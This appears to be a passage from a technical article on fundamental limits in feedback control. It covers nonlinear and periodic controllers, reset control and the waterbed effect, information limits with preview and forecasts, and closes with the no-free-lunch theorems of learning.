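| Tracking, unknown plant gain | Largest value | Linear periodic | Nearly as good as if the gain were known |

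### Worst-case energy

The earlier plant with a zero at 2, y(k) = u(k) − 2u(k−1), shows why a nonlinear controller gains nothing in the energy norm. Let the disturbance d be a smoothed version of a signal r, with d(k) = 0.5d(k−1) + r(k). The goal is to limit the ratio of the error's size to r's size for every r, where size is the square root of energy. Without control, this ratio approaches 2 when r changes slowly. A linear controller can compute d(k) from the error and its own past inputs, and set u(k) = −d(k)/3. The error is then e(k) = (4/3)r(k), so the ratio is 4/3 for every r.

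No controller can do better. Suppose r halves at every step (1, 1/2, 1/4, …). Then d(0) + d(1)/2 + d(2)/4 + … is 16/9. As with the single pulse earlier, the plant's output contributes nothing to this sum, so the error's energy is at least 0.75 × (16/9)², or about 2.37. The energy of r is 4/3, so the ratio of sizes is again at least 4/3. This bound holds for nonlinear and adaptive controllers, even one that knows r in advance.

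In *Robust Control of Linear Time-Invariant Plants Using Periodic Compensation* (1985), Khargonekar, Poolla and Tannenbaum proved the general result for linear time-varying controllers. They isolated the part of the disturbance response that is orthogonal to everything the controller can produce. No controller can change that part, so its size is a lower bound on the size of the whole response, and a time-invariant controller attains this bound. Feintuch and Francis obtained the same result independently in *Uniformly optimal control of linear feedback systems* (1985). Khargonekar and Poolla extended it to nonlinear controllers in *Uniformly optimal control of linear time-invariant plants* (1986).

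These theorems compare worst cases over all disturbances, so they are consistent with the earlier example, in which a controller that multiplies the last two errors did well only against one particular disturbance.

### Disturbances of limited size

Many disturbances, such as the vibration of a running motor, never die out. Their total energy is infinite, so engineers measure them by their largest value. Shamma and Dahleh's *Time-varying versus time-invariant compensation for rejection of persistent bounded disturbances* (1991) shows that time variation doesn't help against these disturbances either. Its main observation is that a time-varying controller must maintain its level of performance uniformly over time. The disturbance can begin at any step, so a guarantee on the largest error has to hold from step 1,000 onwards as well as from step 0. Performing very well at some times doesn't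 improve a controller's worst case, because the disturbance may be most harmful when the controller is weakest.

Averaging can turn a periodic controller into a time-invariant one with a smaller worst-case error. Suppose a periodic controller gives the closed loop e(k) = d(k) − aₖd(k−1), with aₖ alternating between 0 and 1. If the disturbance d stays between −1 and 1, the error e can reach 2 when aₖ = 1. Shifting the controller by one step swaps the steps where aₖ is 0 with those where it is 1. Averaging the original and shifted closed loops gives e(k) = d(k) − 0.5d(k−1), which is time-invariant and has an error of at most 1.5. Averaging also lowers the worst-case ratio of error to disturbance in the energy norm, from 1.62 to 1.5.

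The average of several closed loops can't have a larger gain than the worst of them. If the plant is linear, some stabilizing controller produces this average loop, although the engineer can't find that controller by averaging the original controller's settings. Schmid, in *Limitations of nonlinear periodic sampled-data control for robust stabilization*, applies this construction to nonlinear periodic controllers and shows that the resulting time-invariant controller is at least as robust to unstructured errors in the plant model. It is strictly more robust unless the shifted loops respond in essentially the same way to the signals that cause the worst case. But if the periodic controller is nonlinear, the averaged one generally is too, so this argument alone doesn't show that a linear controller would do as well.

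Nonlinear controllers can do better than any linear controller against bounded disturbances. Stoorvogel (1995), in *Nonlinear L1 optimal controllers for linear systems*, proves that they can make the worst-case ratio of largest error to largest disturbance strictly smaller. Miller (2005), in *Weighted Sensitivy Minimization in the Presence of an Uncertain Gain*, says they have this advantage at least for plants with several inputs and outputs.

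A single-step example shows how the advantage arises. A controller measures three disturbances d₁, d₂ and d₃, each between −1 and 1, and chooses one number u. The four errors are

d₁ − u, d₂ − u, d₃ − u and d₁ + d₂ + d₃ − u.

The best linear controller sets u = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)/2, and its largest error is 1.5, for example at (1, −1, −1). A nonlinear controller can instead set u halfway between the largest and smallest of the four numbers d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₁ + d₂ + d₃. No two of these numbers differ by more than 2, so the error is at most 1.

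Other theorems show that, under additional assumptions, nonlinear controllers have no advantage against bounded disturbances. One approach is to derive a lower bound for all nonlinear controllers that linear ones attain in some special cases. The other is to assume that the controller is smooth enough to have a linear approximation, and to use that approximation to construct a linear controller with the same performance. The halfway rule violates the smoothness assumption because it has a kink at zero, caused by the largest and smallest numbers changing places when the disturbances change sign. Any rule with a derivative at zero acts like a linear rule on very small disturbances, so its ratio of error to disturbance is at least 1.5 for those disturbances.

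The smoothness assumption matters only if the guarantee is a ratio that must hold for disturbances of every size. If the engineer knows that the disturbances reach 1 and cares only about the absolute size of the largest error, a rule with a slightly rounded kink is smooth and still keeps that error close to 1.

### Uncertain plants

So far the controller has known the plant exactly. With an uncertain plant, the result depends on the type of uncertainty.

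Unstructured uncertainty means that the engineer knows only how large the model's error can be. In Schmid's formulation, the real plant is P₀ + ΔW, where P₀ is the model, W is a fixed filter, and Δ is any stable system with a gain below r. Δ can be nonlinear, time-varying or both. Let T be the response of the rest of the loop, from the output of Δ back to its input. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability for every such Δ if the gain of T is at most 1/r. Under Schmid's conditions the converse also holds, so a controller whose T has a larger gain does not stabilize the loop for some permitted Δ. The most robust controller therefore minimizes the gain of T. Minimizing that gain is mathematically the same kind of problem as worst-case disturbance rejection, where nonlinear controllers have no advantage in the energy norm.

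In *Nonlinear time-varying controllers for robust stabilization*, Poolla and Ting (1987) prove that nonlinear time-varying controllers do no better than linear time-invariant ones at robustly stabilizing a class of plants with unstructured, infinite-dimensional uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that no finite list of parameters can describe. They conclude that adaptive control offers no advantage for this task.

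The result is different if the only unknown is a constant, such as the plant's gain. The gain margin is the ratio between the largest and smallest plant gains that one controller can handle. For the plant k(z − 2)/(z − 3) with unknown k, Khargonekar and colleagues report that time-invariant controllers can't reach a gain margin of 2.25. They construct a controller that repeats every two steps and stabilizes the plant for every k from 0.5 to 5, a gain margin of 10. At odd steps it applies 18 times the current error. At even steps it ignores the new measurement and applies 108 times the previous error.

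To see why this works, write the plant as x(n+1) = 3x(n) + u(n) with output k(x(n) + u(n)). Without disturbances, the pair of actions multiplies the state x by

9/(1 + 18k)

every two steps. This is 0.9 for k = 0.5 and about 0.1 for k = 5, and it is below 1 for every k above 4/9. A high gain is dangerous with time-invariant control because it moves one of the closed-loop poles towards the plant's zero at 2, which is unstable. Khargonekar and colleagues avoid this by treating each pair of steps as one step of a plant with two inputs and two outputs. The zero at 2 then no longer blocks every combination of inputs.

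Time-varying controllers can make the gain margin as large as desired if the plant responds without delay and its unstable poles are distinct. They also improve the margin when there is a delay, but the analysis doesn't give the best possible design for that case. In one example with a delay, time-invariant control can achieve a gain margin of at most 1.116, while a two-step controller achieves at least 1.45.

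The two-step controller tolerates a wide range of gains, but it can greatly amplify disturbances. With k = 1, a single disturbance of size 1 at an odd step produces an error of about 31 three steps later. If the gain is known to be 1, the best time-invariant controller keeps the error to at most 5 times the size of any disturbance, where size is the square root of energy. Khargonekar and colleagues note that maximizing the gain margin and minimizing the sensitivity are equivalent problems for time-invariant controllers. They are not equivalent for time-varying controllers, because time variation improves the gain margin without lowering the minimum sensitivity.

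Khargonekar and colleagues also prove that one periodic controller can stabilize every plant in any finite list. For each plant, they choose a controller that brings the state exactly to zero in a finite number of steps, then run these controllers in turn. When the controller for the actual plant runs, the state goes to zero and stays there.

Suppose, for example, that x(k+1) = 2x(k) + bu(k) + w(k), where b is either 1 or −1 and the disturbance w(k) stays between −1 and 1. No linear, time-invariant controller stabilizes the plant for both values of b. A controller that alternates between u = −2x and u = 2x stabilizes it for both, but every other step it acts in the wrong direction, and the state can reach 5. If b is known, a controller can keep the state between −1 and 1.

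An adaptive controller can perform almost as well without knowing b. Suppose the state starts between −1 and 1. The controller uses u = −2x until the state leaves this range, which can happen only if b is −1, and then switches permanently to u = 2x. The state leaves the range at most once and never exceeds 5 in magnitude. But if b can change at every step, no controller can keep the state bounded, because for any action u, one of the two signs of b makes the next state at least twice as large as the present one, apart from the disturbance.

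Miller obtains a similar result with a linear periodic controller for continuous-time plants. The unknown gain can be positive or negative but must lie in a bounded range that excludes values near zero. In each period the controller sends the plant a small test signal and uses the response to estimate the correction it needs. It then cancels the effect of the test and applies the correction. For every gain in the range, the controller can bring the worst-case tracking error as close as desired to the best that a time-invariant controller achieves when the gain is known.

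Miller's guarantee applies only to plants that respond to their input through a single integration, and only to the tracking of references that have passed through a low-pass filter. It doesn't bound the effect of measurement noise. The controller estimates the gain by dividing the difference between two successive measurements by a number that shrinks as sampling becomes faster, so the fast sampling required for the proof would amplify the noise in those measurements.

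In *Robust control of linear time-invariant plants using switching and nonlinear feedback*, Khargonekar and Poolla (1989) present stability results for two types of uncertainty as evidence for what they call the plant uncertainty principle. The uncertainty is either purely parametric, where the unknowns are a finite set of constants, or purely unstructured, where the controller knows only a limit on the size of the model's error. In these results, adaptation helps with parametric uncertainty if the unknowns stay fixed long enough for the controller to identify them, but it does not help with unstructured uncertainty.

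Most real plants have both types of uncertainty. Khargonekar and Poolla think nonlinear time-varying controllers are very likely to be better for such plants, but they leave open how the advantage depends on the relative amounts of each type.

### Reset control

Engineers who build precision machines often claim that reset control overcomes the waterbed effect. The idea goes back to J. C. Clegg, who in 1958 proposed an integrator that sets its output to zero whenever its input crosses zero. An ordinary integrator responds to sin ωt with −(cos ωt)/ω, which lags the input by 90 degrees. The Clegg integrator starts from zero in each half-cycle, so its output is this cosine plus a square wave of height 1/ω that has the same sign as the input. The part of the output at frequency ω is

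(1/ω)[(4/π) sin ωt − cos ωt],

which lags by only 38 degrees. This is a phase advantage of 52 degrees.

Under Bode's gain–phase relation, which is a separate result from his sensitivity integral, the way gain changes with frequency determines the phase of a stable, linear, minimum-phase system. A gain that falls in proportion to 1/ω therefore comes with a lag of 90 degrees. The Clegg integrator's gain falls at the same rate with less lag, so a designer can raise the gain at low frequencies without reducing the phase margin.

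Chen, Saikumar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the Waterbed Effect*, tested this on a precision stage whose position sensor had a resolution of 10 nanometres. They started from a linear controller and gradually increased the share of reset action, retuning each time to keep the calculated phase margin constant. When the stage followed a triangular scanning path, the root-mean-square error fell from 480.1 nanometres with the linear controller to 331.5 with the most reset action. The average power of the response to sinusoidal noise between 300 and 1,000 Hz fell by 0.86 to 3.44 decibels. The measured sensitivity peak also stayed below the linear controller's, and Chen and colleagues concluded that they had overcome the waterbed effect.

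Their data contain an inconsistency. Dividing the measured complementary sensitivity by the measured sensitivity should recover the open loop, but the result showed hardly any improvement in noise attenuation and more phase than the design predicted. They suspect that this division is not valid for a nonlinear loop and call for further investigation.

The calculation of the phase advantage also ignores harmonics, because it uses the describing function, which keeps only the part of the output at the input frequency. The Clegg integrator's square wave contains components at 3ω and 5ω, with 26 and 16 per cent of the amplitude of the output's component at ω. In a closed loop these harmonics become part of the error.

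*Band-Passing Nonlinearity in Reset Elements* (Karbasizadeh, Ahmadi Dastjerdi and colleagues, 2020) shows how much they can matter. It compares three controllers with the same bandwidth and phase margin on a precision stage following a 5 Hz sine wave.

| Controller | Root-mean-square error | Largest control signal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear PID | 465 nm | 0.448 V |
| Conventional reset | 1,320 nm | 6.980 V |
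| Reset limited to a band of frequencies | 346 nm | 0.297 V |

PID, the standard industrial controller, acts on the error, its integral and its derivative. Based on the describing function, both reset controllers should have had more gain than the PID controller at low frequencies and so tracked better. In practice, the conventional reset controller had almost three times the PID controller's error. The other reset controller confined the nonlinear behaviour to frequencies near the bandwidth, where the extra phase is useful, and had 26 per cent less error than the PID controller. In tests at other frequencies, its root-mean-square error remained lower than the PID controller's over most of the range up to about 17 Hz, above which the harmonics increased again.

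*Robust Performance Analysis and Nonlinearity Shaping for Closed-loop Reset Control Systems* (2025) likewise warns that using only the first harmonic can cause unpredictable errors, and develops a method that includes all the harmonics.

### Phase limits and entropy limits

Whether reset control "beats the waterbed effect" depends on what the phrase means. *Frequency Domain Design of a Reset-Based Filter* (2025) lists the gain–phase relation and the waterbed effect as separate limits of linear control. The Clegg integrator overcomes the gain–phase relation in the sense that its first harmonic has a combination of gain and phase that a linear filter with the same slope can't have.

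In *Continuous Reset Element*, Karbasizadeh and HosseinNia (2021) interpret the waterbed effect as a trade-off between a loop's transient response and its steady-state accuracy. Reset control can also escape some linear limits of this kind. If the open loop of a linear system contains two integrators, the error after a step in the target must add up to zero over time, so the output has to overshoot. A reset removes this requirement by erasing part of the stored sum. Karbasizadeh and HosseinNia place a filter before the reset element so that the element responds to a mixture of the error and its rate of change. In simulations, they obtain a step response without overshoot. However, *Higher-Order Harmonics Reduction in Reset-Based Control Systems* (2025) points out that this type of filter amplifies measurement noise, which can trigger unwanted resets.

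None of these results violates the entropy limit h(e) ≥ h(d), which holds for every causal controller in a loop with a delay, including a reset controller. The experiments didn't test this limit because they used sine waves and planned scanning paths. These signals are predictable, so the limit allows a controller to remove them completely.

A real test would use a stationary Gaussian disturbance. If the open loop is stable and contains no hidden randomness, a stationary linear loop has an average log gain of zero. For a reset loop under the same conditions, the average equals J(e) by Fang's equation for the sensitivity-like function, and J(e) is positive whenever the errors are not Gaussian. Resets generally make the errors non-Gaussian, so the reset loop amplifies more on average than a linear one.

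For some plants, a linear controller can match the reset loop at every frequency. Suppose the plant is stable, has a stable inverse apart from a one-step delay, and matches its model exactly. If a reset controller achieves a given error spectrum against a stationary Gaussian disturbance, an engineer can divide that spectrum by the disturbance spectrum and scale the ratio down until its average logarithm is zero. Under some technical conditions on the spectra, a linear loop exists whose |S|² equals this scaled ratio or comes as close to it as desired. Up to that approximation, its error power is no higher than the reset controller's at any frequency. Chen and colleagues' stage had a delay of 0.25 milliseconds, about five sampling steps, so this construction doesn't apply to it directly.

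## Preview, prediction and side information

Engineers use the word "forecast" for both prediction, which extrapolates from the disturbance's own past, and preview, which comes from a separate signal, such as a measurement of the wind upstream of a turbine. Only preview relaxes the entropy limit h(e) ≥ h(d), because only preview carries information about the disturbance's innovations.

### Prediction from the past

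An earlier example used the disturbance d(k) = 0.9 d(k−1) + w(k), where w is memoryless Gaussian noise of variance 1. Subtracting 0.9 d(k−1) leaves w(k), which cuts the variance from about 5.3 to 1 but doesn't change the entropy rate.

No causal controller without preview can get below 1, because w(k) is independent of everything earlier. Fang and Zhu point out that for a Markov disturbance, in which only the latest value matters for what follows, their lower bound depends on the entropy of d(k) given only d(k−1). A longer memory or a larger predictive model therefore doesn't help here. If successive errors are still correlated, the controller hasn't reached the bound and the predictor can be improved.

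The predictor is a linear loop with S(z) = 1 − 0.9/z. Its gain is 0.1 at the lowest frequency and 1.9 at the highest, and the average of log₂ |S| is zero, as Bode's integral requires. The variance falls because the disturbance has most of its power where the gain is low. The disturbance's power spectrum is 100 at the lowest frequency and 0.28 at the highest, and the loop flattens it to 1 at every frequency. Prediction thus reduces the variance by placing the amplification where the disturbance is weak, but it doesn't lower the average of log₂ |S|.

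Delay makes prediction less effective. If a correction takes two steps to act, the controller can subtract only 0.81 d(k−2), which leaves a variance of 1.81. With a three-step delay, the variance is 2.47.

### Preview through a limited channel

Now suppose an upstream sensor measures each innovation w(k) with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1/3, and the reading r(k) reaches the controller in time. The best estimate of w(k) is 0.75 r(k). Subtracting it as well reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.25, which no predictor could do. The error's entropy rate falls by one bit per step, which is also the rate at which the readings carry information about the disturbance.

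Martins and colleagues proved that this exchange of one bit for one bit is the best possible. In their set-up, the disturbance takes some time to travel to the plant. Meanwhile an encoder observes it and sends a message to the controller through a channel of capacity C. They give sight and hearing as biological examples, since an animal's eyes and ears warn it of a physical contact before it happens, but with limited resolution. If C were infinite, the controller could cancel the disturbance completely. If C is zero, the classical limit applies. For a Gaussian disturbance, Martins and colleagues show that

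(1/2π) ∫ log₂ √(Φₑ/Φ_d) dω ≥ Σ max{0, log₂ |λᵢ|} − C,

where the integral runs from −π to π and the λᵢ are the plant's eigenvalues. The encoder, like the controller, can be any causal system. The plant must meet the same conditions as in the bound without preview, and the error must become stationary in the long run. They define the left side in the limit of vanishing measurement noise, because such noise would add to the error and hide the benefit of the preview.

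If the innovations aren't Gaussian, the bound is lower by the difference between the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance and their own entropy. For uniform innovations this difference is 0.25 bits. If the error never becomes stationary, the right side of the inequality still bounds h(e) − h(d).

The proof changes the earlier entropy argument only at the step that required everything else random in the loop to be independent of the disturbance. Let Rₖ be the list of preview messages received up to step k, and Dₖ the list of past disturbances as before. Then

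h(d(k) | Dₖ, Rₖ) = h(d(k) | Dₖ) − I(Rₖ; d(k) | Dₖ).

The last term is the number of bits that the messages reveal about d(k) beyond what its past already reveals. For a predictor, this term is zero, because its forecast is a function of Dₖ. Over n steps, these terms add up to at most the total information that the messages carry about the disturbances. Processing a message can't add information to it, so the rate is at most the capacity of the channel. This gives

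h(e) − h(d) ≥ (information rate about the initial state) − (information rate of the preview).

The first rate is at least the sum over unstable eigenvalues, for the same reason as in the data-rate theorem, and the second is at most C.

### A scheme that attains the bound

When the channel adds white Gaussian noise, its capacity is ½ log₂(1 + SNR), where SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Martins (2006), in *An Information Theoretic Viewpoint to Performance Bounds of Feedback Systems*, builds a scheme for this case out of linear parts:

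1. The encoder filters the disturbance to recover its innovations and sends them through the channel.
2. The receiver multiplies each message by SNR/(1 + SNR), which gives the best estimate of the innovation.
3. A copy of the filter that shaped the disturbance turns these estimates into an estimate of the disturbance itself. The controller subtracts it when the disturbance arrives.
4. Ordinary linear feedback stabilizes the plant and acts on whatever disturbance remains.

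After step 3, the remaining disturbance has 1/(1 + SNR) of the original power at every frequency, which is a reduction of exactly C bits. By Bode's integral, the feedback in step 4 adds back the sum over unstable eigenvalues, so the total equals the bound if the feedback controller is stable.

Martins and colleagues also show that the average of the squared sensitivity, Φₑ/Φ_d, over frequency is at least 2 raised to the power of twice the right side of their theorem. The table gives both bounds for a stable plant and for a plant with one unstable eigenvalue at 2.

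| SNR of the preview channel | Capacity C (bits per step) | Lowest average log gain, stable plant | Lowest average log gain, eigenvalue 2 | Lowest average squared sensitivity, eigenvalue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1/4 |
| 63 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 1/16 |

With a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, the preview exactly offsets the plant's instability. With a ratio of 15, the average squared sensitivity can be as low as 1/4. The loop L(z) = 1.5/(z − 2) achieves this. The preview reduces the disturbance to a quarter of its amplitude and the loop doubles what remains, so the error has half the disturbance's original amplitude at every frequency. Each further bit of information requires roughly four times the signal-to-noise ratio.

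For linear feedback, a waterbed effect remains at the new level. Once the scheme uses the channel's full capacity, retuning the feedback to lower the sensitivity at some frequencies raises it at others.

### When the information arrives

The bound depends on the capacity of the preview channel but not on the lead time, the interval between the message and the disturbance. Martins and colleagues describe the lead time as very difficult to include. Their Gaussian scheme attains the bound at any lead time, but they expect other channels to fall short of it, especially when the lead time is small.

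For example, a noiseless digital link that carries one bit per step has the same capacity as the Gaussian channel with a signal-to-noise ratio of 3. Suppose the plant is stable and the disturbance is memoryless Gaussian noise of variance 1. If each bit must describe the disturbance that is about to arrive, the best the sensor can do is send that disturbance's sign. The controller then subtracts 0.80 or −0.80, and the error variance is 0.36. With a long lead time, the sensor can encode many future values together, and the error variance can approach the bound of 0.25.

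Lead time matters even more if the controller's actions take effect slowly. In Martins and colleagues' set-up, the control action enters the plant at the same point as the disturbance and acts on it immediately. Suppose that a correction takes three steps to act on the disturbance d(k) = 0.9 d(k−1) + w(k). Exact preview then reduces the minimum error variance from 2.47 to 1.81 with a lead of one step, to 1 with two steps, and to zero with three. An exact preview signal carries infinitely many bits in all three cases, so the capacity bound doesn't distinguish between them.

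Information can also arrive after the disturbance. Zhao, Gupta and Cortes (2015), in *The effect of delayed side information on fundamental limitations of disturbance attenuation*, find that delayed information can lower the log integral of the sensitivity function only if the plant is unstable, and can do so even when the disturbance is white noise. Delayed information contains nothing about the next innovation, so h(e) ≥ h(d) still holds. But the average log gain is normally above zero in an unstable plant, and delayed information can bring it closer to zero.

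In one example, the plant is x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), and the controller can observe the output x(k) only through the error e(k) = d(k) − x(k). With a memoryless Gaussian disturbance of variance 1 and no side information, the error variance is at least 4. If the controller also learns each d(k) exactly, one step late, it can compute x(k−1) as d(k−1) − e(k−1), work out x(k) from its last action, and choose u(k) = −2x(k). The next state is then zero, so the error equals the disturbance. The variance falls from 4 to 1 and the average log gain from one bit to zero. The controller no longer has to learn the plant's state from noisy errors alone, so the errors need not carry one bit per step about the initial state.

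### Preview for plants that respond in the wrong direction

For nonminimum-phase plants, lead time determines how much preview can achieve. With the plant y(k) = u(k) − 2u(k−1), the total squared error for a single pulse was at least 0.75 because the controller couldn't act before the pulse arrived.

If the controller learns of the pulse three steps earlier, it can apply the inputs −1/8, −1/4 and −1/2 and then stop. The output is −1/8 at the first of these steps, zero at the next two and exactly 1 when the pulse arrives. The only error is 1/8, so the total squared error is 1/64, or 0.016, compared with a smallest possible total of 0.75/64, or 0.012. Because the zero is at 2, each additional step of preview halves the smallest possible error (the square root of this total). Cutting that error to a tenth or less of what it would be with no preview takes four steps of preview, or 25 if the zero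 is at 1.1.

Middleton, Chen and Freudenberg (2004), in *Tracking sensitivity and achievable H∞ performance in preview control*, study how finite preview changes the limits that such zeros impose on worst-case tracking. For the pulse, the Poisson integral requires the weighted average of the error's log₂ size over frequency to be at least zero without preview, and at least −m bits with m steps of preview. For tenfold suppression over the lower half of the band, the minimum amplification falls from about 7,600 without preview to about 260 with one step and about 9 with two. With three steps, the integral no longer requires any amplification.

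*Optimal tracking performance* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2001) also examines how much preview can improve tracking over feedback alone, including for reference signals that grow exponentially.

### Forecasts and the controller that knows the future

Another way to measure the value of preview is to compare a controller with one that knows every future disturbance. In *Control Capacity*, Ranade and Sahai (2017) credit this idea to Davis, who defined the value of information as the cost that the second controller saves. Davis observed that knowing the future noise turns a control problem with uncertainty into a set of problems without it, one for each possible noise sequence. Computer scientists who study online control call the extra cost of a real controller its regret.

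Consider the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), where w is memoryless noise of variance 1, and let the cost at each step be x² + u². A controller with a forecast horizon of H knows w(k), …, w(k+H−1) exactly when it chooses u(k). If it knew all future values, its best action would be

u(k) = −0.618 [x(k) + w(k) + 0.382 w(k+1) + 0.146 w(k+2) + …],

where each weight is 0.382 times the one before. With a finite horizon, it replaces the unknown values with their mean, zero. The table shows the long-run average cost.

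| Forecast horizon H | Average cost per step | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.618 | 1.171 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.171 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.451 | 0.004 |
| Unlimited | 0.447 | 0 |

Each additional step of forecast multiplies the regret by 0.146, the square of 0.382. Distant disturbances matter little because feedback will have time to correct them. Over T steps, the total regret is about 1.171 × 0.146ᴴ × T, so the forecast horizon H needed to keep it below 1 grows only with the logarithm of T. A four-step forecast is enough for T = 1,000, and an eight-step forecast is enough for T = 1,000,000.

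The rate depends on how heavily the cost penalizes control effort. If the cost is x² + 100u², the controller must spread its corrections over many steps, and each extra step of forecast reduces the regret by only 18 per cent. Even the clairvoyant controller has a positive cost, 0.447 in the first example, because cancelling a disturbance takes control effort. The entropy bound would not show this minimum, since exact forecasts contain infinite information.

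Side information about the plant itself can help a controller much more than the same number of bits about an additive disturbance. Ranade and Sahai study actuators with an unpredictable gain B(k), where the state evolves as x(k+1) = a(x(k) + B(k)u(k)) plus noise. They define a control capacity, in bits, and show that a controller can stabilize the plant if this capacity exceeds log₂ |a|. To keep the mean square of the state bounded, the relevant capacity is the maximum over d of −½ log₂ E(1 + Bd)², where d here denotes the controller's gain.

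Suppose B is 1 or 3 with equal probability at each step. The best gain is −0.4, the capacity is 1.16 bits, and the controller can stabilize the plant only if |a| is below about 2.24. If the controller receives one bit of side information per step before it acts, it can identify B and cancel the measured state exactly, so it can stabilize the plant for any a. With an additive disturbance, one bit of preview per step can lower the average log gain by at most one bit.

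### Forecasts that may be wrong

A forecast can come from a faulty sensor or from a model that no longer fits its surroundings. In a linear plant, a bounded forecast error doesn't cause instability as long as the controller adds the forecast to a stabilizing feedback law. The error acts like another disturbance and can still degrade performance.

In the example with cost x² + u², suppose the controller receives a forecast ŵ of the next disturbance w and treats λŵ as the true value. The number λ measures its trust in the forecast. If successive disturbances are independent, the average cost is

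0.618 + E(w − λŵ)².

The following table gives this cost for three kinds of forecast, each with variance 1.

| Trust λ | Correct forecast | Unrelated to the disturbance | Correct size, wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 + 1 = 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.87 | 2.87 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 2.62 | 4.62 |

In research on untrusted predictions, consistency means good performance when forecasts are correct, and robustness means a limit on the damage from bad ones. A controller that can't tell correct forecasts from bad ones must trade one for the other. Suppose the forecast is ŵ and the controller acts as if the disturbance were f. Its error is |ŵ − f| if the forecast is correct and |ŵ + f| if the forecast has the wrong sign. These errors add up to at least 2|ŵ| for any f, even one chosen by a nonlinear rule, so reducing the first below |ŵ| raises the second above it. If forecasts can be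 arbitrarily large, putting any fixed weight λ > 0 on them also allows arbitrarily large losses, so the controller has to cap the forecasts it accepts.

Because the controller observes each disturbance afterwards, it can learn over many steps how much to trust the forecasts, by setting λ to the value that would have worked best so far. If the quality of the forecasts doesn't change, the extra cost E(w − λŵ)² approaches 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between forecast and disturbance. A forecast that always has the wrong sign then becomes as useful as a correct one, since the controller learns to reverse it. For Gaussian signals, 1 − ρ² equals 2^{−2I}, where I is the mutual information between w and ŵ. The long-run benefit therefore depends on how much information the forecasts contain, as in the capacity bound, and a constant error of scale or sign doesn't reduce it.

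The trade-off returns if the quality of the forecasts can change. Suppose they are correct for 1,000 steps and then always have the wrong sign. A controller that weighs its whole history equally needs another 1,000 steps to bring λ to zero. Over that period, its extra cost totals about 2,000, compared with 1,000 for a controller that ignores the forecasts. A controller that uses only the last 20 steps brings λ to zero in about ten. But with so little data, its estimate of λ is less accurate, which raises the extra cost by about 5% when the quality of the forecasts is mediocre but steady.

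Learning can't help if an independent coin toss decides whether each forecast has the right sign. The forecast still gives the exact size of the disturbance, so its mutual information with the disturbance is infinite, and the entropy bound sets no limit on the controller's performance. But the disturbance is equally likely to be ŵ or −ŵ, so its expected value is zero, and the controller does best to ignore the forecast.

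## No-free-lunch theorems as a conservation law for learning

In the last example, a controller could learn nothing from past forecasts because an independent coin toss set the sign of each new one. Every learner is in this position under the assumption of the no-free-lunch theorems, which give equal weight to all the ways the unseen data could turn out. Averaged this way, no learner's errors are lower than those of guessing. David Wolpert found an early version in 1992, Cullen Schaffer published one in 1994 as a "conservation law for generalization performance", and Wolpert published the best-known form in 1996.

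### The theorem and its proof

In supervised learning, a target function assigns a label to every possible input. The learner sees the labels of some inputs, the training data, and has to guess the rest. Suppose the labels are 0 or 1 and three inputs remain unseen. Eight labelings of these inputs, from 000 to 111, fit the training data equally well. The learner's guess depends only on the training data, so it is the same in all eight cases. If the guess is 010, it has no errors in one case, one error in three cases, two errors in three cases, and three errors in one case.

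| Errors | Labelings | Number of labelings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 010 | 1 |
| 1 | 110, 000, 011 | 3 |
| 2 | 100, 111, 001 | 3 |
| 3 | 101 | 1 |

Any other guess gives the same counts, because an error is a place where the labeling differs from the guess. The average is 12/8, or 1.5 errors on three inputs, an error rate of one half. The same argument works for any number of unseen inputs and any training labels, so the error rate is also one half when averaged over all target functions. Measured against guessing, every learner's gains and losses therefore add up to zero, which is Schaffer's law.

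The counts stay the same if the learner finds out each label before guessing the next. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give the example of someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories, and three errors in one history.

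Wolpert's theorem also covers noisy labels and learners that guess at random. It holds for any input distribution, as long as the average over labelings is uniform. With ten possible labels instead of two, every learner's average error rate is 90 per cent.

The theorem counts errors only on unseen inputs. If seen inputs counted too and the training data covered half of all inputs, a learner that memorized them would have an average error rate of one quarter. The result also depends on how errors are scored. If the learner may guess any number between 0 and 1 and the penalty is the squared distance from the label, always guessing 1/2 gives a penalty of 0.25 per input, while guessing 0 or 1 gives 0.5 on average.

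### Search and sequential decisions

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a similar theorem for optimization, where an algorithm searches for good values of an unknown function by evaluating it one point at a time. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) restates the theorem: the sum of an algorithm's expected performance over all functions is the same for every algorithm and depends only on how one measures performance. An algorithm that does well on one set of functions must therefore do correspondingly badly on the rest.

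For example, suppose that a function takes the value 0 or 1 at each of three points and the algorithm can evaluate two of them. However it chooses them, each of the results 00, 01, 10 and 11 occurs for two of the eight possible functions, so it finds a 1 for six of the eight. Using the first value to choose the second point doesn't help, because that value carries no information about the others.

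No-free-lunch theorems do not seem to have an established version for sequential decision problems, in which actions change the situation that later actions face. One can construct a version by assuming that an independent coin toss decides the environment's response to each possible history of actions and observations. All decision rules then have the same average reward, but such an environment has no recurring patterns.

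If an environment repeats itself, learning can help even under a uniform average. Suppose each of two levers either always pays 1 or never pays, with all four combinations equally likely, and an agent has two pulls. If it pulls the first lever twice, it earns 1 on average. If it stays with the first lever after a win and switches after a loss, it averages 1.25. The reverse rule averages 0.75. This advantage doesn't appear in the optimization theorem because the theorem counts only evaluations at new points. A controller is in the same position as the agent with the levers, because it acts on the same plant at every step and past responses help it predict later ones.

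### Comparison with Bode's integral

The no-free-lunch theorem and Bode's integral both fix a total, but they have different premises.

| | Bode's integral | No-free-lunch theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What is summed | The logarithm of one loop's gain, over frequencies | One learner's errors, over target functions |
| Where the weights come from | The mathematics of the loop | An assumed uniform prior |
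| What enforces the total | Causality, since corrections arrive at least one step late | The lack of any link between seen and unseen labels |
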